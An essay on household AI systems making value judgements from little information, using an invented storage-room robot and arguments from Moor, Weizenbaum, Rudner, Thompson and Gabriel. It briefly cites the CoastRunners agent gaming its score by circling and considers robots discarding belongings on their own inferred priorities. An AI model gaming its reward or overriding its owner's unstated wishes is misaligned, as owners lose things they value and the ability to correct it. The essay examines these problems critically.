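# Letting household AI make value judgements from little information, and where it should stop

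## What does a household computer do when it makes a value judgement?

A household system is any assistant, smart-home controller or robot that senses a home and can act in it, such as a smart speaker, a thermostat that learns a routine, a network of cameras or a robot vacuum. Older systems mostly carried out commands and timers. Many newer ones run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and their makers promise that owners no longer need to spell everything out. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025), a survey of household automation, describes a shift from systems that wait for a command to systems that act first. A system that acts first has to guess what somebody wants. That guess often contains a value judgement, which is a judgement about what is better, worse, permissible or owed to someone, rather than about facts.

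### The box in the storage room

In an invented case, someone tells a robot to "clear the storage room" and leaves for work. The robot finds a box of old letters behind a broken lamp and some paint tins. It can keep them, discard them or ask.

Some of the questions this raises are factual, such as what is in the box, who wrote the letters and to whom, whether copies exist, and whether damp has made the letters unreadable. A camera, a scanner or a look at the postmarks could in principle answer these. Other questions are about whether the letters matter, and to whom, and whether the owner's wish for an empty room matters more than a sister's wish to have them. Finding the facts can also raise a question of value, because the surest way to learn what the letters are is to read them, and the owner may not want a machine or the company behind it to do that.

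Facts help answer the value questions but don't settle them. Suppose the robot establishes that the letters date from 1987, that a former husband wrote them and that nobody has opened the box in twelve years. The owner might be unable to bear looking at the letters but distraught to lose them, or might have forgotten them long ago and be glad to have the shelf space. Words like "rubbish", "clutter" and "old stuff" make the jump from fact to value easy to miss because they seem only to describe objects, but a system that sorts a room into rubbish and everything else has already judged what deserves keeping.

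### Authority, ability and two senses of deciding

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguished the power to make a decision from the ability to make it. Having the power means being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Only one person at a time has the power to make the decisions of a United States president, though many people may have the ability. Delegation gives a system the authority to make a decision, but it doesn't settle whether the system will decide well. However well a household robot would judge its owner's old letters, it has no authority over them until someone grants it. Once the owner says "do what you like with all of it", the robot has that authority, even if it cannot tell a love letter from a gas bill.

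Moor had a practical reason for insisting on this. He wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control," and he thought that calling a computer only a tool people use to decide hides how much control they give up.

In the storage room, nobody knows how much authority the robot has been given. It surely has permission to move the paint tins. Whether it may destroy somebody's letters is much less clear, and it already has the box in its gripper. Chandra and Navneet recommend that users decide when to cede control and always remain able to take it back. That works well for lamps and thermostats, but it helps with the letters only if the owner steps in before the recycling lorry comes.

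Moor also distinguished two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, to decide is to arrive at a course of action, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding also includes finding out which options exist, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. A robot with the rule "paper goes in the recycling" decides about the letters only in the narrow sense. It decides in the broad sense if it looks at the dates, checks whether the owner has kept similar things elsewhere, estimates how much the owner would regret the loss, and then puts the box back on the shelf.

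Moor argued that a machine can weigh options, using A. L. Samuel's checkers program as his example. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a formula whose terms each stood for some feature of the board. Over many games it adjusted the weights of those terms, and it eventually beat a human champion. Moor thought the program's lack of consciousness was no reason to deny that it made decisions, since people choose their clothes and steer through heavy traffic with little awareness of deciding anything. Similarly, a household robot doesn't need to care about the letters to make a value judgement. Its choice of action only has to depend on some estimate of what is better, permissible or owed.

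Checkers is a favorable example for the machine, though, because a series of moves either ends in a win or does not. Moor calls this deciding under clear standards. Under fuzzy standards, as in the choice of a career, people find it hard to sort outcomes into correct and incorrect, so the reasons for a decision become a larger part of the evidence about whoever made it. The decision about the letters falls under fuzzy standards too, so if the robot keeps the box and nobody ever mentions it, that does not show that the robot judged well.

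### What the system does not know

A household computer has little information when the evidence fits several readings of a situation that call for different actions. The amount of evidence matters little. A single beep from a smoke alarm may be enough to act on, while a year of hallway footage may not show whether an object is a keepsake or forgotten junk.

A household system usually lacks background. It can see that a mug is chipped, but not that the owner's dead father drank from it. It records habits without the reasons for them. An owner who never goes into the storage room may be indifferent to what is there, or grieving, or avoiding the stairs because of a bad knee. The evidence may also leave out people whom the decision affects, such as a sister who wants the letters but may never have spoken to the robot. The system also misses much of family life, which happens on the phone, in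 the car, in rooms without a camera, or in the decades before anyone bought the system.

Missing information of this kind is a different failing from bad judgement. Moor made this point against a critic who regarded computers as permanent outsiders to human affairs. He said the critic's argument confuses lack of information with lack of competence, because an informed outsider may decide perfectly well. In the storage room, the two failings can produce the same result, a box of letters in the recycling, but they need different remedies. If the robot lacked the information about whose letters they were, asking the owner would have helped. If it had that information and threw them out anyway, the owner needs a better robot, or one with less authority.

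### Instructions, inferred wishes and unprompted acts

The word "guess" covers three tasks that differ in how much the system has to go on.

A robot interpreting an instruction starts from words that somebody addressed to it. "Clear" might mean empty, tidy or make passable, and the robot has to choose a meaning, but the owner has at least raised the subject.

Acting on an inferred preference takes the system further from anything the owner said. An inferred preference is an unstated wish that the system attributes to a person based on their words, habits or surroundings. If the owner has thrown out old bank statements every spring, the robot may infer that the letters can go too. In doing so, the robot extends the owner's habit to letters and assumes that the owner would regard them as the same sort of thing as bank statements.

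When a household computer acts unprompted, it also has to decide whether to act at all. Suppose nobody has mentioned the storage room, but the robot detects damp near the box on its way to the charger. It moves the box to a dry shelf, or sends the sister a message about it. Because nobody asked it to do this, it also needs some authority to act. One possible source is a standing permission, which is a person's advance consent to a kind of action, so that the system need not ask each time. Most people would think such a permission covers moving a box out of the wet. It might not cover writing to the sister, particularly if she and the person who gave the permission are not on speaking terms.

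Real products often combine these tasks. An assistant that turns off a lamp because the owner seems to have fallen asleep is inferring a preference and acting on it without being asked.

### What the products of late 2026 sense and remember

Alexa+ is the language-model version of Amazon's assistant. Amazon offers it to everyone in the United States, free to Prime subscribers, and reports tens of millions of users. Amazon's Echo speakers and displays supply its sensor data, which comes from cameras, microphones, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar and accelerometers. Amazon uses this data, for example, to start a morning routine when a particular person appears. The Echo Show 16, a display introduced in October 2026, can recognise a user from five metres away, compared with 2.4 metres for the previous generation, according to Tabletowo's *Amazon znów rozwiązał worek z nowościami. Jest na czym oko zawiesić*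 (2026).

Alexa+ can also use what a user has told it before, if the user has opted in. BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* gives the example of a parent who mentions on a Tuesday that a daughter is allergic to peanuts and asks on the Friday for a bakery to make her birthday cake. According to Amazon, as reported in Shivam's *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, the assistant can also learn preferences and routines, recognise members of the household, and consider the time of day and the location inside the home.

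Google's counterpart is Gemini for Home. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that it entered early access in October 2025 as the replacement for Google Assistant. The voice assistant was still in early access when Google updated it on 25 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026). Subscribers to the top plan get written descriptions of what their cameras record ("dog barking and digging in garden"), a search function for past events and an evening summary called Home Brief. Part of the system's memory is facts that users choose to save. In Google's (2026) example, a user saves "our nanny's name is Alice", and the system then looks for Alice's face when asked when the nanny came home. GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026) reports that outside AI agents can now create automations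 through Google Home, but that Google blocks security-relevant actions.

Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains that the cameras describe sound only after movement or the sight of a person, animal, package or vehicle has started a recording. The supported sounds are nine non-verbal ones, including breaking glass, screaming and gunshots, so a quarrel behind a closed door leaves no entry. Google also lists as a known issue that a caption may name a familiar person who appears alone but leave out the names when several people are in the picture, as they are for much of the day in a family home.

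The robots that both platforms can direct are vacuum cleaners. Amazon was already inviting their manufacturers in 2020 to let Alexa start acting without a request, as Grossman (2020) announced in *Coming Soon*. The robot in the storage room is more capable than these, since it can open a box and carry it to the bin.

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies that sell the products, and it describes what the functions are for more than how well they work. Google says that Gemini helps write its release notes and that they may need correction. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* reports that early Alexa+ users complained of inconsistency and faulty memory, and had to check its work.

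### Where the judgement sits

At one end of the range, a household computer carries out a rule that the user wrote. A user can tell Alexa+ to lock the front door, turn off the living-room lights and lower the thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit at ten every night. Google Home has similar if-then statements for locks and robot vacuums, and BGR's *3 Cool New Features Your Google Home Just Received In May 2026* (2026) points out that users have to program them themselves. The rule may be a bad one, for instance if it locks out a son who forgot his key, but any value judgement in it is the user's.

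Automations that start from a camera require the system to perceive more, but not to make more value judgements. Since May 2026 a subscriber has been able to type a description of an event, such as "Raccoon near trash bin" or "Car door left open", and have any connected device respond when a camera detects it. The system has to judge whether the scene matches the description, which is a factual question. The person who wrote the automation has already made the value judgement that raccoons at the bin warrant a floodlight. Google advises users to describe only things that the camera can clearly see, which also keeps the factual question separate from the value judgement. An owner who typed "someone suspicious at the door" would be asking the system to decide who deserves suspicion.

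Vague requests leave a little more to the system's judgement. "Make the living room a little warmer" doesn't specify the number of degrees. When a user remarks that a room is too hot, Alexa+ can turn on the air conditioning, judging for the moment that comfort is worth the electricity and that nobody else in the room minds the draught. These are small judgements, and the user can correct them in seconds. Some requests that seem vague are only missing a fact. In November 2026 Google changed its assistant to ask "Which bedroom?" when several devices fit a command, where it might earlier have guessed. The answer identifies a lamp without revealing anything about what the person values.

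Alexa's Hunches feature relies on inferred preferences, which Alexa guesses from what it observes of the home. By default, Alexa offers these guesses as suggestions, but the user can let it act on them automatically, as Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* explains. Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* describes the settings where the user chooses the kinds of device, such as lights or plugs, and can add the thermostat separately. This gives Alexa standing permission to switch off the lights when it estimates that the owner is out or asleep. That estimate is factual, but the conclusion that the lights should therefore be off is a value judgement. It can be wrong even when the estimate is right, for example when a parent goes to bed and deliberately leaves the hall lamp on for a teenager.

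According to the best-known figure, Alexa started more than 30 per cent of smart-home interactions without a spoken request (Amazon, 2022). That total includes Hunches, but also Routines, which can be rules that users set up themselves, such as turning on a lamp at seven. The figure therefore does not show how often household systems act on guesses like this.

Manufacturers make some value judgements in advance, so neither the user nor the system makes them when the system acts. Droid Life (2026) reports that Google Home now offers ready-made automations so that users need not start from what the company calls a blank canvas. A user who accepts one also accepts somebody else's idea of how an evening should go. Amazon's new bedside clock, the Echo Time, can detect lighter sleep and wake a person between 10 and 60 minutes before the alarm. The clock measures the sleep phase, but a designer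 decided that a gentler awakening can be worth up to an hour of lost sleep. Moor illustrated the general pattern with a company whose spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff. The computer has only worked out which fifth of the staff has the least seniority, after people decided to lay staff off and to choose them by seniority.

The clearest cases of judgement by the system itself are functions that select what matters. Amazon describes Alexa+ as proactive "when it's important", for instance when traffic is heavy or a gift the user wanted is on sale, so somebody or something has to decide what counts as important. The assistant can also assign to-do list items to family members, which touches on who owes what work to whom. Google's Home Brief reduces a day of recordings to a few lines. Google makes the camera features available only to adult administrators of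 the home, so other people in the house may appear in a summary they cannot open. Whether the summary should include a teenager's return at two in the morning depends on how one weighs a parent's worry against the teenager's privacy.

The closest comparison to the storage-room robot may be a picture frame. The Alexa Photo Frame, another of the October 2026 products, can choose photographs by features such as smiles and seasons and filter out screenshots and other clutter, according to Business Standard's *Amazon unveils five new Alexa-powered Echo devices for home*. But a screenshot may preserve the last message from a friend who has died, and a picture in which nobody smiles may be from a funeral and the only one in years with the whole family in it. The frame makes much the same judgement as a robot that sorts letters from junk, with as little information about the history. Its mistakes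 do little harm, because it only leaves a picture off the screen and the owner can still browse the collection by hand.

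## Are there value judgements a computer should never make?

A photo frame would choose better pictures if it knew which ones came from a funeral. Joseph Weizenbaum believed that for some decisions no such improvement would be enough. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the 1960s and saw people credit the simple program with human qualities. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

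### Weizenbaum's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Some decisions require compassion and wisdom as well as calculation.
2. People acquire compassion and wisdom by living a human life.
3. A computer does not live a human life, however intelligent it is.
4. People should therefore not give such decisions to computers.

The first step rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which someone can eventually program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can include emotions and other factors that can't be expressed mathematically, according to the summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum gave the decisions of judges and psychiatrists as examples of those that computers should not make.

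Weizenbaum (1976) explained the middle steps of his argument in *A Response to John McCarthy*. McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, had drafted a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book and understood him to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum answered that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. His argument rested on socialization, by which he meant the knowledge that a computer or a person acquires from experience of the world. Because a computer's experience must differ from a person's, he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence over "a certain range of human affairs".

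The conclusion also needs Weizenbaum's premise that the basis of a decision matters apart from its result. Without it, someone could accept that a computer has no compassion and still use it because its decisions turn out well. Weizenbaum granted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions, but he objected, in a passage that Moor quotes, that they would necessarily do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

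He explained his reason most clearly when writing about psychotherapy by computer. He pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cured" certain mental disorders, and he asked what harm the cure had done to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that a patient whose therapist was a machine would come to see himself as a mere object. That harm comes from having a machine as a therapist, so it would remain even if the treatment cured many patients.

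In the storage room, the robot can calculate the age of the letters and the years since anyone opened them. Whether to keep letters that one cannot bear to read is a choice in Weizenbaum's sense, and the robot has never kept anything for such a reason. Even if it correctly puts the box back on the shelf, Weizenbaum would call the basis for its decision unacceptable.

It is less clear that Weizenbaum would have treated a decision about a box of letters like a prison sentence. In his reply to McCarthy, he did not define the "certain range of human affairs" to which his argument applies. Unless we know which household decisions fall within that range, the argument either fails to cover the letters in the storage room or also covers decisions as minor as a photo frame leaving out a picture of an aunt because she isn't smiling.

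McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) disputes the second step. It offers people who are both deaf and blind as a counterexample, since they develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's despite very different experience. The example is only partly convincing, because they also get hungry, grow up in families and lose people they love, and so share most of human life with people who see and hear. A better counterexample would be a mind that had learned about people without living as one. Language models come closer to that because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, and researchers can test how much they have learned about household situations.

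McCarthy also rejected the comparison with lobotomy. If the operation destroys essential parts of a personality, he argued, it doesn't cure anybody. This argument is useful because it includes what Weizenbaum wanted to protect in the definition of success. One can then check whether a particular machine therapist's patients come to see themselves as objects, and McCarthy proposed testing for side effects as medicine does. He didn't support any existing computer psychotherapist and thought work on one was premature.

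### Moor's reply

Moor similarly held that how well a computer can perform any intellectual task is an empirical question, and that for most kinds of task nobody yet knew whether computers would match people. He was equally impatient with enthusiasts who were sure they would and critics who were sure they would not.

A good record is enough evidence of a computer's competence when standards are clear, as in checkers. If the standards are fuzzy, one can ask for reasons, as a student might ask a professor to justify a grade. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections and could show them how it had arrived at its advice. It contained more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Moor thought that inspecting the program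 can also help, but that good enough performance makes this unnecessary, just as people judge each other competent without examining each other's brains.

Moor replied that Weizenbaum's "bases" could mean either the computer's internal operation or the justifications it would give. He thought Weizenbaum had not shown that either was unacceptable in every possible case. A computer judge might cite detailed precedents or offer a superb theory of justice. Moor conceded that perhaps none ever will, but he said this was a prediction, which Weizenbaum had presented as a necessary truth.

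This reply succeeds against the word "necessarily", but it does less to show that anyone could certify the storage-room robot. An owner's silence is poor evidence that the robot judged well, so certification would depend heavily on the robot's reasons. The owner can check a reason such as "Kept because the letters are handwritten and you keep similar ones in your desk". But a language model generates its explanation as further text, which can be persuasive without describing what determined the choice, whereas MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice. Moor's second kind of evidence is therefore easier to obtain now than in 1979, but weaker.

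Competence doesn't settle the matter even for Moor, since people may have reasons to keep a decision that a computer would make well. He considered three rules for when they should, and rejected all of them as general rules:

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* A computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if it diagnosed illness far better than physicians, the lives saved would outweigh the physicians' wish to do it themselves.
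- *Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Suppose that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths, and that accidents soared whenever a passenger took over. Moor thought there would then be a persuasive argument for not letting passengers take over.

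The owner of the letters would presumably judge them better than the robot. That alone is no reason to refuse its help, because the owner may have bought the robot to avoid spending a weekend sorting through paint tins. The third rule applies more strongly here than on the roads Moor imagines, because the owner cannot override the decision once the lorry has taken the letters away, and no lives depend on making it final.

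Other philosophers have been more reluctant to give up the power to override computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that John Ladd wanted people to be able to take back control wherever a computer error might be disastrous. Arthur Kuflik distinguished overriding a computer case by case from correcting it through periodic reviews, much as a patient may follow a doctor's advice for months and then reconsider whether to trust the doctor. A monthly review would be enough for a robot that dims the lights, but a robot that throws things away would need a review before the recycling is collected, while the items can still be recovered.

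### The limit Moor kept

After rejecting all three rules, Moor proposed that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or what priority each should have. His list of these values includes human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth and understanding.

Moor's limit follows from his empirical method. We can call a decision competent only if we have a standard to judge it by, and those standards come from basic values. By definition, there are no further goals to check basic values against, so nobody could collect a record showing that a computer was good at choosing them. Since people want computers to work for human ends, Moor saw no reason to let a computer replace those ends with others.

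He thought the prohibition would have little downside, because basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. In the storage room case, the robot could work out how to help the owner both keep an orderly house and remember the past, but it could not decide that order matters more.

### Rudner and the size of the error

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who has worked on computer ethics for decades, thinks nobody can observe this limit. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) suggests that it is impossible to keep the choice of values away from computers because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making.

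Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that facts and values are intertwined in science because scientists have to make value judgements to do their job. Many scientists in the 1950s agreed that values influence which problems they study, but thought values had no place in the reasoning that followed. Rudner replied that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, and no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and "bad" here has its ordinary ethical sense.

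Rudner observed that people demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The statistics may be the same in both cases, but the required confidence differs because a mistake would have different consequences. He noted that conventional significance levels, such as 5 per cent, had no rigid theoretical justification.

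The robot's hypothesis is that nobody wants the letters. Suppose it discards anything it is at least 95 per cent sure nobody wants. If its estimates are accurate, somebody will have wanted about one in twenty of the things it discards at exactly 95 per cent confidence. This hardly matters for old newspapers, but a lost letter can't be replaced. A threshold of 99.9 per cent would protect nearly all the wanted letters, but the robot would seldom be that sure, so the room would stay full. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much clutter to accept to avoid losing a letter. That looks very much like setting a priority between order and memory, which Moor wanted to reserve for people, and it is already part of the seemingly factual question of whether anyone wants the box.

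Rudner considered the objection that a scientist need only report the probability and let somebody else decide whether it is high enough. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*. This answer is weaker than the rest of his argument. People often act on a rough probability without first accepting a hypothesis about it, and if they always had to, they would need another hypothesis about that one, and so on without end. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She drops his narrow assumption about the form in which scientists report their results, and repairs his answer to the objection by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

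This objection is less available to the robot than to the scientist. If the robot is going to empty the room by itself, it cannot stop at estimating a probability, because it has to put the box somewhere. It could tell the owner how sure it is and let the owner decide whether that is sure enough. But it would still need to judge when to ask, since asking about every scrap of paper would leave the owner making every decision. The theory of action thresholds offers a precise way to weigh the possible errors when deciding whether to ask, but it does not specify how much each error matters.

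Rudner's argument proves less than Johnson needs, because it shows only that somebody has to weigh the possible errors, and that could be a person. The manufacturer could fix the robot's figure, or the owner could say "if in doubt, keep anything handwritten". Similarly, Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, because judgements that people make unconsciously leave part of the method out of control. But no owner can set a figure for everything in the house in advance, so the robot has to weigh whatever the rules don't cover. A rule about handwriting, for example, treats love letters and shopping lists alike, and misses a printed train ticket that someone has kept for thirty years.

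### Basic values and everyday ones

Moor's limit depends on being able to tell basic values from other values. He wanted to prevent large abuses, such as a computer promoting computer welfare at the expense of human welfare or treating inconsistency as a mark of good reasoning, and a household AI's decision about a box of letters involves nothing like that.

If the limit covers only the general list of human values, the robot can throw out the letters without violating it, since it is still serving human happiness, though clumsily. If the limit covers every ranking of one value above another, the robot can do almost nothing. Switching on the air conditioning ranks comfort above saving electricity, and reading a letter to find out whether it matters ranks understanding above privacy. Moor's remark that the limit would not restrict computers very much suggests that he meant the narrow version.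 But he also included priorities among values, which household decisions often involve.

Small decisions can also add up to a large one. A robot that throws things out whenever it is in doubt, for the sake of tidiness, might never make a choice that anyone would call basic. But after ten years, the house would contain very little from before the robot arrived, and the family would be living with a ranking of order above memory that no single discard had established.

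Moor's limit works better if it depends on who ranked the values rather than on how grand they are. A robot that keeps the letters because the owner has said that handwritten things stay is applying a priority that a person set. If the owner has said nothing and the robot bins them because clear shelves usually please people, it has supplied the priority itself. This version of the limit restricts ordinary decisions, which Moor's own version hardly does. It also has a gap, because people don't have a complete ranking of what they value. An owner may discover what the letters are worth only on holding them again, and until then there is no priority for the robot to apply.

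The word "our" is also a problem. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, recommend that researchers speak of values instead of ethics, because anyone who speaks of values has to state which ones they mean and whose. They regard values as plainly relative, which many philosophers would dispute, but the advice is good even for someone who disagrees. Saying that a robot "respects human values" leaves open whose values it should follow when the sister asks for the box.

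### Can anyone test for this kind of competence?

Moor's approach requires that people can find out whether a computer is competent. Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, argued in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985) that people cannot do this for some roles. He was writing about single-purpose systems that would act unsupervised, from automated bus drivers to computers that launch missiles on warning of an attack.

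He observed first that some systems cannot be tested realistically, either because failure would do too much harm or because nobody can recreate the situation they are built for. These systems have to be tested in simulation. But the simulation's designers describe the world in the same categories they used to specify the system, so the test can show that the system meets its specification but not that the specification includes everything relevant. In 1960, for example, an American early-warning radar worked as specified and raised an alert over echoes from the rising moon.

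Thompson accepted the thermostat as an exception because its failures do little harm and temperature is almost always the only thing that matters to whether the furnace should be on. For more complicated tasks, people keep thinking of "But what if..." doubts. A person can respond to these by considering something that is usually irrelevant, but a special-purpose system can't. Thompson concluded that complex tasks with a real effect on people require at least something like general human intelligence, and that there is no reliable test for it because nobody can write an exam that covers unexpected situations.

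His difficulty with real trials hardly applies to the storage room, because a manufacturer could have robots sort a thousand rooms and let the owners check every item before it left the house. The difficulty with simulation remains. Designers who label their test objects "keepsake", "document" and "rubbish" will learn how well the robot applies those labels, but not what it does with letters that are evidence in an inheritance dispute, or with an ugly vase that the owner displays only when a certain aunt visits.

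The distinction between special-purpose and general systems has also changed since 1985. A robot that runs on a language model is not limited to a few dimensions chosen in advance, and it may well bring up the inheritance without being programmed to. Thompson's argument against narrow systems therefore applies less to newer household systems. His point about testing still holds, because a robot that handles a hundred surprises in a trial may mishandle the next one.

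But the same is true of people. Thompson himself remarked that the training of doctors, judges, pilots and nurses mostly does not test for sensitivity to the unexpected, which everyone takes for granted. Householders ask even less of the people they trust with their belongings. Someone who lends a key to a neighbor or lets a nephew clear out the storage room has no proof that the neighbor or nephew can recognise a keepsake. If the lack of a conclusive test disqualifies the robot, it seems to disqualify them too.

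The comparison is fair as far as proof goes, but the owner does have evidence about the nephew. The nephew grew up in a family, has presumably kept a few useless things himself, and behaves in recognisable ways at funerals, so he would probably stop when he came to a bundle of old letters. This is close to Thompson's own conclusion that the only test people could sensibly trust is the one they apply to each other, passing as human in ordinary life. A robot's success in a hundred storage rooms gives weaker grounds for expecting good sense in the next, because its mistakes may not resemble human ones.

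But Thompson's standard is too high for most household tasks. He accepted that society must make a moral and political decision about how much risk to tolerate for the benefits of automation, and he thought the automated power grid was probably worth its occasional blackouts. A family can reasonably accept the risk that a robot will throw away a good paint tin. The stakes are higher with the letters, and much higher if a robot has to decide within seconds whether someone lying on the floor needs an ambulance.

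### The machine's nature and its ignorance

We can test whether people object to what a machine is or to what it doesn't know by imagining that it knows everything relevant. If the robot has learned all that the owner's closest friend could say about the letters, Moor's main objection is gone, since he would accept an informed outsider as a judge. Weizenbaum is harder to place. *Judging Computation* links part of his unease to the use of computers where people don't understand the decision problem well enough, which more knowledge could fix. His second step, about socialization, also concerns knowledge, but of a kind he thought nobody could convey in a briefing. Only his remark about "correct" decisions made on unacceptable bases clearly still applies to a fully informed robot.

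A recent version of the argument mixes the two objections in a similar way. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that a computer's knowledge of morality would be superficial, because people know that torture is wrong partly from having felt pain. This is still a claim about understanding. Careful tests should eventually reveal any mistakes the robot makes about letters because it lacks such experience, and if it makes none, their owner has little reason to object to that lack.

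The Oxford essay then objects that computers' decisions are different in kind from those of moral agents, rather than morally worse. Only a person harmed by a moral agent can say that somebody has wronged them. No amount of information answers this objection, because it is about the machine's nature. John Snapper, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put the objection in terms of regret. He thought that a computer could choose deliberately but could not have the appropriate attitude to its choice afterwards.

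If the nephew throws out the letters, the owner can be furious with him, and he can be sorry and try to make up for it. The robot may apologize, but on Snapper's view it feels no regret. Moor agreed that the computers he was discussing are not morally or legally responsible for what they do. He concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask what a computer is competent at and why it should decide instead of a person. For most of the things in the storage room, that seems the better conclusion. The owner needs someone to answer for the loss, whether the manufacturer or the relative who told the robot to clear everything, and that doesn't require barring the robot from the room.

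More information may not be enough when part of what someone is owed is another person's attention. If the letters are gone, somebody has to tell the sister. Even if the robot told her kindly and at a good moment, she might reasonably feel that her own family should have done it, and knowing more would not make the robot the right one to tell her. The robot's ignorance is a greater obstacle when it deals with the box itself, since an owner who wants the shelf cleared may not care who or what clears it, as long as the letters are still there in the evening.

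## How much can a few words and habits reveal about what someone wants?

A robot told to "clear the storage room" has to work out what to do from those four words, what it has seen the owner do, and the state of the room. How well it can do this depends partly on what it is trying to find out. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could aim at. The system could go by what a person says, what they mean, what their behaviour suggests they prefer, what they would prefer if they were rational and informed, or what is good for them.

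### Five aims in one storage room

If the robot follows the instruction literally, it removes everything in the room, including the lamp, the paint tins, the letters and perhaps even the shelves, since nobody said to leave them. Gabriel's warning example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel also mentions CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which an AI agent learned to maximise its score by going round in circles and never finished the race.

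If the robot is meant to act on the intention behind the words, it needs to know why the owner wants the room clear. If a guest is coming on Friday, the owner probably wants space for a bed, so the tins can go and the box can move to the attic. Gabriel thinks that grasping intentions may take a complete model of human language, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Even such a model would not be enough if the owner had forgotten the letters were there, because the owner would then have no intention about them. Gabriel refers to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that intentions belong to larger plans, which people leave partly blank and fill in later. In this case, the owner's plan does not yet cover the letters.

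Suppose a household robot has to decide whether to recycle a box of a former husband's letters, and it goes by the owner's revealed preferences, meaning those it infers from behaviour. The owner throws out old bank statements every spring and never touches the box, so the robot recycles the letters. The same approach could also lead it to keep them, if it had seen the owner carry the box through two house moves. Gabriel points out that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually face. The owner has dealt with bank statements many times, but may never have had to decide what to do with the letters.

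The robot might instead act on what it thinks the owner would want if fully informed. Suppose the former husband died last month and the owner has not heard. The robot keeps the letters because it expects the news would change the owner's mind. This requires correcting the preferences it observes, and Gabriel notes that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. More information also doesn't always make people kinder, since an owner who learned that the sister wanted the letters might want them burned for that reason.

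Finally, the robot could act in the owner's interests, even against the owner's wishes. Gabriel believes people disagree less about the main ingredients of a good life than about most questions of value, and his list includes health, social relationships and autonomy. But these can conflict over a single box. Family ties are a reason to keep the letters, the owner's peace of mind may be a reason to get rid of them, and autonomy is a reason for the robot to leave the matter alone.

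Gabriel prefers a sixth aim, following moral principles that combine a person's directions with limits on what the system may do. These principles could give the sister's claim weight of its own, whereas the other aims mostly count it only as far as the owner cares about it.

For most things in the room, the choice of aim makes no difference. The robot would throw out a dried-up paint tin under any of them, for example. The choice does matter for the letters, but to follow any aim except the literal one, the robot would need evidence that it mostly lacks.

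### The hall light

A habit looks like better evidence than a single sentence because it repeats. But repetition helps only if the possible explanations predict different behaviour.

Suppose a household system records that a woman switches off the hall light at eight o'clock three evenings in a row. She may like the hall dark, or she may be keeping the light from shining under the door of the room where her grandson is staying for the week. The system has no sensor in that room, so it has no way to determine which reason is right.

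While the boy is there, both explanations call for a dark hall at eight. After he goes home on Sunday, the system should keep switching the light off if she likes the dark. If she did it for him, the light should stay on, because she uses the stairs in the evening. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible accounts of what a person wants.

Bayes' rule shows how little the system has learned. To get the new odds between two hypotheses, the rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the system starts with odds of 3 to 1 that she likes the dark, and that under either hypothesis she switches the light off on nine evenings out of ten while the boy is there. The likelihood ratio for each dark evening is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so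 the odds are still 3 to 1 after three evenings. They would also be 3 to 1 after thirty dark evenings if the boy stayed for a month.

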